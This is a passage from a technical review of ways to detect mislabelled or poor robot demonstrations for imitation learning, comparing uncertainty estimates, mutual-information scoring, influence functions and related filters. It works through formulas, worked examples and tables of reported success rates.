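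This is surprising, because RIME failed on another task with simulated errors at the same rate, even with 10,000 preferences. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of error differ. The simulated teacher was as likely to get an obvious comparison wrong as a close one, while the students probably disagreed with the experts mostly in close calls, where an error matters less. Some of their answers may also have reflected a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues agree that the gap between real and simulated errors needs more study. The result comes from only one task and five people, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that random flips are a harsher test than a real teacher's errors.

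RIME also tested whether an uncertainty estimate improves the filter. Its reward model is an ensemble of three networks, and the software uses their disagreement to choose which attempts to show the teacher. The researchers also used this disagreement to set the filter's tolerance, making it looser for unfamiliar attempts. On the two-legged walker with 30 percent errors, setting the tolerance from disagreement, alone or combined with the spread of the losses, worked less well than using the spread alone. The researchers suggest that disagreement jumped after every batch of questions and made the filter too loose for new answers. The comparison covers one task and a very small ensemble, so it is weak evidence against uncertainty estimates in general.

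### Instructions that don't match the movement

The audit of robot recordings by Holk and colleagues does use an uncertainty estimate, but to decide which sensors to trust. Their method, MMPF, represents each recording separately as the head camera, the wrist camera and the joint readings captured it. For each of these, it looks at the labels of the 30 most similar recordings and at the average recording for each label, and turns them into a probability for every label. The weight of sensor $m$ is then

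$$r_m = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

where $H(p_m)$ is the entropy of its probabilities and $C$ is the number of possible labels. A sensor that can't distinguish the labels at all has a weight of 0. MMPF multiplies the sensors' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the products to add up to 1.

| Sensor | "Pick up" | "Place" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head camera (blocked) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
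| Wrist camera | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Joint readings | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Combined | 0.83 | 0.17 | – |

If the given label is "place", MMPF flags this recording and proposes "pick up". MMPF is unlikely to memorise the labels, because it trains no network on them and doesn't count a recording among its own neighbours.

Holk and colleagues gave 30 percent of the recordings a wrong label on purpose, so these errors were artificial as well. On 2,980 real-robot recordings of bottles and mugs, MMPF found 99.2 percent of the wrong labels with almost no false alarms. The entropy weights contributed only a little. Without them, the F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, fell from 91.8 to 89.4. (This score also counts recordings with a faulty camera view, which MMPF often missed.)

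Confident learning had an F1 score of only 66.8 on the same recordings, but this figure is doubtful because it conflicts with another result in the paper. According to the paper, the threshold flagged as many recordings as there were wrong labels, so an F1 score of 66.8 means that a third of the wrong labels went unflagged. With that many misses, confident learning could have ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one at most about 95 percent of the time, but the paper reports 99.6 percent. Confident learning may therefore be better at detecting wrong labels than the comparison suggests.

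After finding a wrong label, one can delete the recording or correct the label. Holk and colleagues compared the two on a real robot that had to focus on, drive to, pick up and place a paper or a mug. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training data | All four stages | Placing only |
|---|---|---|
| With the wrong labels | 73.8 | 50 |
| Flagged recordings deleted | 78.8 | 40 |
| Flagged recordings relabelled | 90.0 | 65 |

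The placing results come from 20 attempts each and could easily be due to chance, but the overall advantage of relabelling over leaving the errors in is fairly well supported, with 80 attempts per policy. Relabelling also makes sense because deleting a mislabelled recording throws away a good demonstration of the movement.

Relabelling depends on choosing the right replacement. A wrong binary rating can simply be flipped, but a wrong instruction from a longer list has several possible replacements. On the bottle and mug recordings, 97.9 percent of MMPF's replacements were correct, and the policy's success rate rose from 62.5 to 77.5 percent. Only 67.2 percent of confident learning's replacements were correct, and the policy trained on them succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, no better than with the errors left in.

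## When uncertainty indicates a bad input and when it does not

Deleting a demonstration because a network is uncertain about it makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. The estimate follows what is in the data, either the spread of the recorded actions or the lack of recordings.
2. The spread comes from the teacher.
3. Something measurable separates the bad input from the good ones beside it.
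4. Removing the bad input, or giving it less weight, improves the policy.

Each of them fails in some ordinary situation.

### Whether the estimate follows the data

A mean-variance network can predict a high variance for a difficult manoeuvre just because it hasn't learned the manoeuvre yet, and it predicts a low variance for a human mistake it has memorised. Monte Carlo dropout can give low uncertainty where there are no training data. Changing the threshold doesn't fix these errors, because the estimates are too high for some good inputs and too low for some bad ones.

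Planting errors is an easy way to measure how often the detector misses bad recordings and flags good ones. Suppose someone reverses the steering in 50 recordings known to be good, retrains the network and counts how many end up above the threshold. If 40 of the 50 do, along with 95 of the other 950 recordings, the detector catches 80 percent of such errors and has a false alarm rate of roughly 10 percent. Real mistakes are often subtler than reversed steering, so the detector will probably catch a smaller share of them.

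### Spread that the teacher did not cause

Sensor noise can make a flawless teacher look inconsistent. Suppose the right steering command changes by 0.1 for every centimetre that a vehicle is off the centre line, and the sensor that measures this offset has a typical error of 3 centimetres. The teacher can see the line and reacts to the true offset, but the software stores each action with the sensor's reading, so the actions stored with any one reading have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Logging the sensor for a minute while the vehicle is parked would reveal the 3-centimetre error, which can be used to calculate the spread expected from a perfect teacher, and only spread beyond that is evidence of bad teaching.

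The teacher may also see something the robot can't. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, give the example of a teacher with a direct view of objects that the robot's cameras can't see. They express the effect as a lower bound:

$$H(A \mid S) \ge I(A;Z \mid S)$$

The left side is the entropy of the action $A$ given the recorded state $S$, and the right side is how much the hidden information $Z$ reveals about the action. Suppose a box hides an object from the camera but not from the teacher. The object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the teacher always reaches to the correct side. $Z$ then reveals 1 bit about the action, so the actions have an entropy of at least 1 bit even though the teacher never makes a mistake. The high uncertainty is still a useful warning, because a policy with only that camera will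 perform poorly. But deleting the reaches to one side would train the policy to miss half the objects.

Some actions are hard to predict even when good operators demonstrate them. Hejna and colleagues scored how predictable the actions of robomimic's better operators were at each time step of the Square task. The score was high while the arm moved freely and lowest around steps 50 to 75, when the arm grasped the nut. If one operator closes the gripper at step 60 and another at step 63, their recorded actions conflict between those steps, although both grasps work. Hejna and colleagues therefore score whole demonstrations and advise against filtering single time steps, which could remove the grasp and keep the easy movement before it.

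### Telling the bad input from its neighbours

The standardised residual identifies bad inputs only if most of the actions at a state are right. If half are right and half are wrong, every input gets the same score.

An expert among novices may score worse than they do. If nine novices take a slow detour and one expert drives straight through a gap, the expert's action is 3 standard deviations from the mean, the same as one bad turn alongside nine good ones. A filter might therefore delete the best demonstration.

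The strategy shown in most demonstrations can also work during teaching but fail when the robot is at work. In *CUPID*'s TuckBox task, a real robot arm has to move a recycling bin under a shelf. The teachers slid the bin in 80 demonstrations and picked it up and repositioned it in 40. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was invisible to the robot. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin, and it failed every time.

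The pick-and-place demonstrations varied more than the sliding ones, so a filter that favours predictable actions rated them worse. A filter based on variance would probably make the same mistake.

Bad inputs are easier to find if they differ from one another. Sojib and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-handled pot. The robot grasped the left handle in 20 demonstrations and the right handle in another 20, and a further 20 demonstrations contained errors. Two filters that rely on consistency found all 20 faulty demonstrations, even though each correct grasp was no more common than the errors. If all 20 had contained the same error, they would have looked much more like a third way of doing the task.

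### Whether removal improves the policy

Recoveries from mistakes are rare, so they look unusual, but a robot may need them. Sojib and colleagues show a coffee-making demonstration in which the robot mishandles the coffee pod and then nudges it upright. They measure how far the robot's state deviates from normal. This deviation is highest at the nudge, then falls over the next 200 time steps as the demonstration gets back on track. Deleting the data around the peak would remove what may be the only example of righting a fallen pod.

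Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, keep such recoveries and try to suppress only the mistakes before them. In 30 demonstrations per task, a person marks each moment when the teacher starts to correct a mistake. A network then learns to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1, with lower values around each mark than shortly before or after it. Each short sequence of actions gets a weight based on the change in estimated progress, $r$:

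$$\alpha = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ over the dataset, and "clip" limits the result to between 0 and 1. A sequence with average progress has a weight of 0.5. A mistake that lowers the estimate far enough has a weight of 0, and the recovery after it can have a weight close to 1.

On four real-robot tasks, with 20 attempts per task, policies trained with these weights succeeded in 80 percent of attempts on average, compared with 41 percent for ordinary behavioural cloning. Weights from a progress model without the marks gave 63 percent. The gain over ordinary cloning was at least 25 percentage points on every task. However, the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with both the mistakes and the recoveries cut out, so it doesn't show how much the recoveries contributed.

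Even perfect detection of clumsy demonstrations may not help if the policy tolerates them. In three robomimic tasks, *CUPID* used the known quality labels to remove the worst demonstrations first, and the diffusion policies' success rate fell consistently on two of them. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. On the easiest task, the policy already succeeded every time with all the data, and about 15 percent of the demonstrations would have been enough. Only the hardest task, which needs two arms, benefited from filtering.

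### Errors that raise no uncertainty

Low uncertainty doesn't show that the teaching is good. A teacher who makes the same mistake every time gives demonstrations that don't conflict with each other, and the mix of demonstrations can be faulty even when each one is correct.

*CUPID* tests this second problem with a robot that has to take a book off a shelf. If nothing is on top of the book, a horizontal pull is enough, but if another book is stacked on it, the robot has to pull vertically. All 120 demonstrations use the right movement, but 60 of the 80 with a white background show the horizontal pull, while all 40 with a dark background show the vertical one. The policy partly learned to choose the movement based on the background. In tests with a white background, it often pulled horizontally even when a second book was on top, and it succeeded only 44 percent of the time. The camera images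 show whether there is a second book, so the demonstrations contain no conflict that a variance estimate could detect.

Uncertainty estimates can also miss pauses. If a teacher stops to think for three seconds and the software records ten actions per second, the dataset gains 30 nearly identical recordings of the robot standing still. These are very easy to predict, so both a variance estimate and the method Hejna and colleagues propose would rate them as good data. Hejna and colleagues recommend filtering out pauses beforehand.

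### How many flagged inputs are actually bad

Even when all four premises hold fairly well, many flagged inputs will be good, because there are usually many more good inputs than bad ones. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 inputs are bad, and a detector catches 80 percent of them with a false alarm rate of 10 percent. It flags 80 bad inputs and 90 good ones, so only 47 percent of the flagged inputs are bad. The table shows how this percentage changes with the share of bad inputs.

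| Bad inputs in the data | Bad inputs flagged | Good inputs flagged | Share of flagged inputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

Such a detector is much better for choosing which inputs to review than which to delete. At a 10 percent error rate, a person who checks the 170 flagged inputs will see 80 of the 100 bad ones, compared with about 17 in a random sample of the same size. Deleting all 170 would reduce the share of bad inputs from 10 to 2.4 percent but also discard a tenth of the good data.

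Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining bad inputs. If the detector caught all 100 bad inputs, the share of flagged inputs that are bad would rise only to 53 percent. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 64 percent. A second pass over the cleaned data does much worse than the first, because only 20 of the 830 remaining inputs are bad. At the same detection and false alarm rates, it would flag 16 bad inputs and 81 good ones.

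False alarms also tend to cluster. Suppose 60 of the 900 good inputs come from a difficult manoeuvre, and the detector's false alarm rate is 80 percent there and 5 percent elsewhere. That makes 48 false alarms in the manoeuvre and 42 elsewhere, so the overall rate is still 10 percent. Deleting the flagged inputs would leave only 12 good inputs from the manoeuvre.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag 64 bad inputs and only 9 good ones, so 88 percent of the inputs flagged by both would be bad. But two networks trained on the same recordings will often be wrong about the same inputs. A different kind of information, such as whether the robot succeeds at the task, is more useful as a second check.

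### Mutual information between states and actions

DemInf, the method by Hejna and colleagues, scores demonstrations by how much they contribute to the mutual information between states and actions:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

$H(A)$ measures how varied the actions are overall, and $H(A \mid S)$ measures how unpredictable they are once the state is known. A high score therefore requires actions that vary from state to state but are consistent within each state.

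Suppose a vehicle meets left and right bends equally often. The table gives the three quantities in bits for four teachers.

| Teacher | $H(A)$ | $H(A \mid S)$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns the right way | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turns the wrong way one time in ten | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always turns the wrong way | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A teacher who always turns left has zero conditional entropy, $H(A \mid S)$, and would look perfect by that measure alone. The mutual information between the teacher's actions and the state is also zero, which shows that the teacher ignores the road. But mutual information can't distinguish a teacher who is always correct from one who is always wrong.

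Calculating these entropies directly is impractical for camera images and continuous movements, so DemInf estimates the score from distances between recordings:

1. Train two networks to compress the states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each.
2. For each recording, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, counting two recordings as close only if both their states and their actions are close.
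3. Count how many recordings lie within this distance when only the states matter ($n_s$) and when only the actions matter ($n_a$).
4. Give the recording the score $-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm.
5. Average the scores over each demonstration and remove the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

A normal recording might have $n_s = 5$ and $n_a = 50$, which gives a score of −5.6. Few recordings match a slip in both state and action, so the search goes further and the counts rise. A slip with $n_s = 100$ and $n_a = 200$ has a score of −9.9.

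On robomimic's Can task with camera images, filtering with DemInf raised the policy's success by more than 10 percent compared with training on all 300 demonstrations. On Square, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on using all the data. In the tests on a real Franka arm, half the demonstrations in each dataset contained deliberate mistakes. DemInf's ranking matched the human labels exactly for loading a dish rack. But for putting a pen in a cup, the policy trained on all 60 demonstrations did slightly better than the one trained on the 30 that DemInf kept.

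DemInf needs no robot trials or quality labels, which is a big practical advantage, but it assumes that every demonstration completes the task. It is closely related to aleatoric uncertainty, because the second term in its formula measures the same inconsistency as a variance output. Its good results therefore offer some indirect support for using variance when the bad demonstrations are erratic. It also fails in the same kind of situation as variance. With the recycling bin, for example, it favoured the smooth sliding that no longer worked.

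### Influence on success

*CUPID* asks how the robot's success would change if a demonstration had more weight in training. The direct way to find out would be to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn, which would take 120 training runs for 120 demonstrations. Influence functions approximate the answer from a single trained policy, using the gradient and curvature of the training loss. The score for a demonstration $\xi$ is

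$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\bigl((s',a'),(s,a)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt by the robot, $H$ is the number of steps in the attempt, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the log-probability of the robot's action $a'$ would rise if the recorded action $a$ had more weight.

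Suppose the robot succeeds once and fails once. Once we sum and divide by $H$, one demonstration contributes 0.6 to the actions in the success and 0.1 to those in the failure, so its score is (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.25. Another contributes 0.1 and 0.7, so it scores −0.3 and is a candidate for removal, even if it is consistent with the other demonstrations.

The method can therefore find majority errors. When the robot kept failing to slide the recycling bin, the sliding demonstrations got low scores because they made those failures more likely. Policies trained on demonstrations filtered or selected by score picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 percent of attempts. On the book task, success rose from 44 to 84 percent because the method removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts, but the improvements are too large to be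 luck.

The researchers also tried adding a score that penalises demonstrations with erratic effects on the policy. This helped when the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight, where the worse demonstrations were uneven and contained retries. In the recycling bin task, however, adding the score brought back the sliding.

The method in *CUPID* requires the robot to attempt each task under the conditions it will face in use. *CUPID* used 25 attempts for each real task and 100 for each simulated one. The rankings of demonstrations stabilised after 25 to 50 attempts on the simpler simulated tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. Scoring the whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy, and someone still has to decide how many demonstrations to remove. The computation may be reusable, since data chosen with a small diffusion policy also improved a large pretrained policy.

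*Quality over Quantity* replaces the robot's attempts with a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour. For each recorded action, it computes $g(s,a)$, the direction in which that recording would shift the network's parameters, scaled to length 1. The score is

$$\max_{(s',a')\in V} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

where $V$ is the set of validation demonstrations. The product is 1 if two recordings would shift the parameters in exactly the same direction and −1 if they would shift them in opposite directions. The method averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

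Its main simulated test uses a robomimic dataset in which half the demonstrations put a can in the bin and half toss it outside. Because the split is even, disagreement alone could not determine which half to keep. Given ten correct examples, the method chose a dataset in which 99.4 percent of the recorded actions came from correct demonstrations, compared with 67.8 percent for the best alternative. The policy trained on this dataset succeeded 99.2 percent of the time.

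A real task, grasping a banana, was harder. Of the 100 demonstrations, 40 were failures. Correct actions made up 83.6 percent of the selected data, compared with 58.7 percent of the full dataset. In both tests, the researchers kept as many demonstrations as there were correct ones, a number that a user often won't know.

The validation examples can also come from the robot's own attempts. In a cabinet-opening task, the policy succeeded in only five of 20 attempts. The method scored demonstrations higher if they resembled the successes and lower if they resembled the failures, and the retrained policy did better than one trained on all the data.

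### Classifiers trained on the robot's attempts

Demo-SCORE, by Chen and colleagues, also learns from success and failure, but it identifies which states occur in successful attempts rather than which demonstrations caused them. It can therefore catch strategies that work for people but not for the robot, such as the spoon grip. Its main simulated experiments used 100 attempts from each of four versions of the policy, more trials than the influence-based methods used.

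The classifier can link failure to the wrong cause. On the book task, failures happened when a second book was on top, so the classifier appears to have treated that book as the cause, according to *CUPID*. Filtering on that basis removes demonstrations of the vertical pull, when the robot needs more of them. On the recycling bin task, the classifier had nothing to learn from because every attempt failed.

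These comparisons put Demo-SCORE at a disadvantage, because *CUPID* used its own implementation of the method and gave it only 25 attempts from one version of the policy for each real task. But more attempts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem with the books, since the second book does make failure more likely.

### Poor segments within demonstrations

Good in Bad, the method by Sojib and colleagues, tries to save the useful parts of flawed demonstrations. In the first stage, a network learns to imitate the teachers while also learning a weight for each demonstration. It lowers the weight of demonstrations whose actions, path or end state differ from most of the others. The second stage splits each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a mug and placing it in a drawer. For every subtask, it computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's features $z$ in the good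 demonstrations, and measures how far each time step is from them:

$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

This distance is the standardised residual extended to several dimensions and applied to features of the state instead of to the action. It can detect a subtask in which each action is reasonable for its state but the robot should never have reached that state. The method then removes the subtasks with the largest average distances.

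In four simulated tasks with demonstrations from real novices, Good in Bad raised average success from 65 to 73 percent. Removing all demonstrations known to be bad gave 71 percent, and DemInf gave 69 percent. The differences between the filters are small, given that results varied by several points between training runs.

The differences were much larger on a real Franka arm that had to pick up a toy-sized load, put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The table gives success rates in percent.

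| Training data | Pick up | Place | Close drawer | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 demonstrations | 20 | 75 | 35 | 15 |
| The 40 good demonstrations only | 45 | 85 | 55 | 15 |
| Filtered by the first stage alone | 55 | 95 | 70 | 45 |
| Filtered with DemInf | 58 | 88 | 80 | 40 |
| Filtered with Good in Bad | 78 | 98 | 93 | 70 |

The result for Good in Bad fits the idea that flawed demonstrations contain useful parts. But the first stage alone, which also removes whole demonstrations, led to three times the success rate of keeping exactly the good ones, and Sojib and colleagues don't explain why. The policy trained on unfiltered data and the one trained on only good data had 20 attempts each, while the others had 40, so chance may account for part of the gap. The size of Good in Bad's advantage is also uncertain.

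The method needs no robot trials, but it needs a script that divides the task into subtasks, and the user has to choose how many to remove. The script can fail when a teacher repeats a step. The method would also fail if the majority were mistaken, as a variance estimate does.

### Direct comparisons with uncertainty

Hejna and colleagues compared DemInf with an uncertainty estimate based on the disagreement between five policies. DemInf ranked demonstrations better overall, and the uncertainty baseline did especially badly on demonstrations from members of the public who had never used the robot. When they trained policies on filtered robomimic data, filtering with the baseline often brought little improvement until most of the data had been removed.

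The baseline in this comparison treats uncertain demonstrations as the ones worth keeping, following earlier work in which robots seek out uncertain states. The comparison therefore doesn't directly test whether uncertain inputs are bad. Hejna and colleagues suggest that selecting for certainty may work better when the dataset is fixed, but they don't report testing this. The baseline also measures uncertainty by disagreement between policies, which is a poor way to find conflicting actions.

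They also tested Gandhi and colleagues' compatibility score, which worked quite well on the Franka tasks. The researchers attribute this to the deliberate mistakes, which were so erratic that the policy's loss alone was enough to identify them.

*CUPID* tried ranking demonstrations by policy uncertainty and by policy loss, but left both methods out of its experiments because they performed relatively poorly. It gives no figures for them and doesn't specify how it measured uncertainty. The closest method tested by Chen and colleagues gives more weight to demonstrations on which the policy's training loss is low. *Quality over Quantity* compares its method with ones that look for similar states, actions or movements, and Sojib and colleagues compare theirs with other filters, none of which uses predictive uncertainty.

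A variance output trained on the demonstrations is the estimate best suited to finding conflicts, but none of these five works reports results for one. A fair test would remove the same number of demonstrations in three ways (by largest standardised residual, with DemInf, and at random) and compare the resulting policies on the robot.
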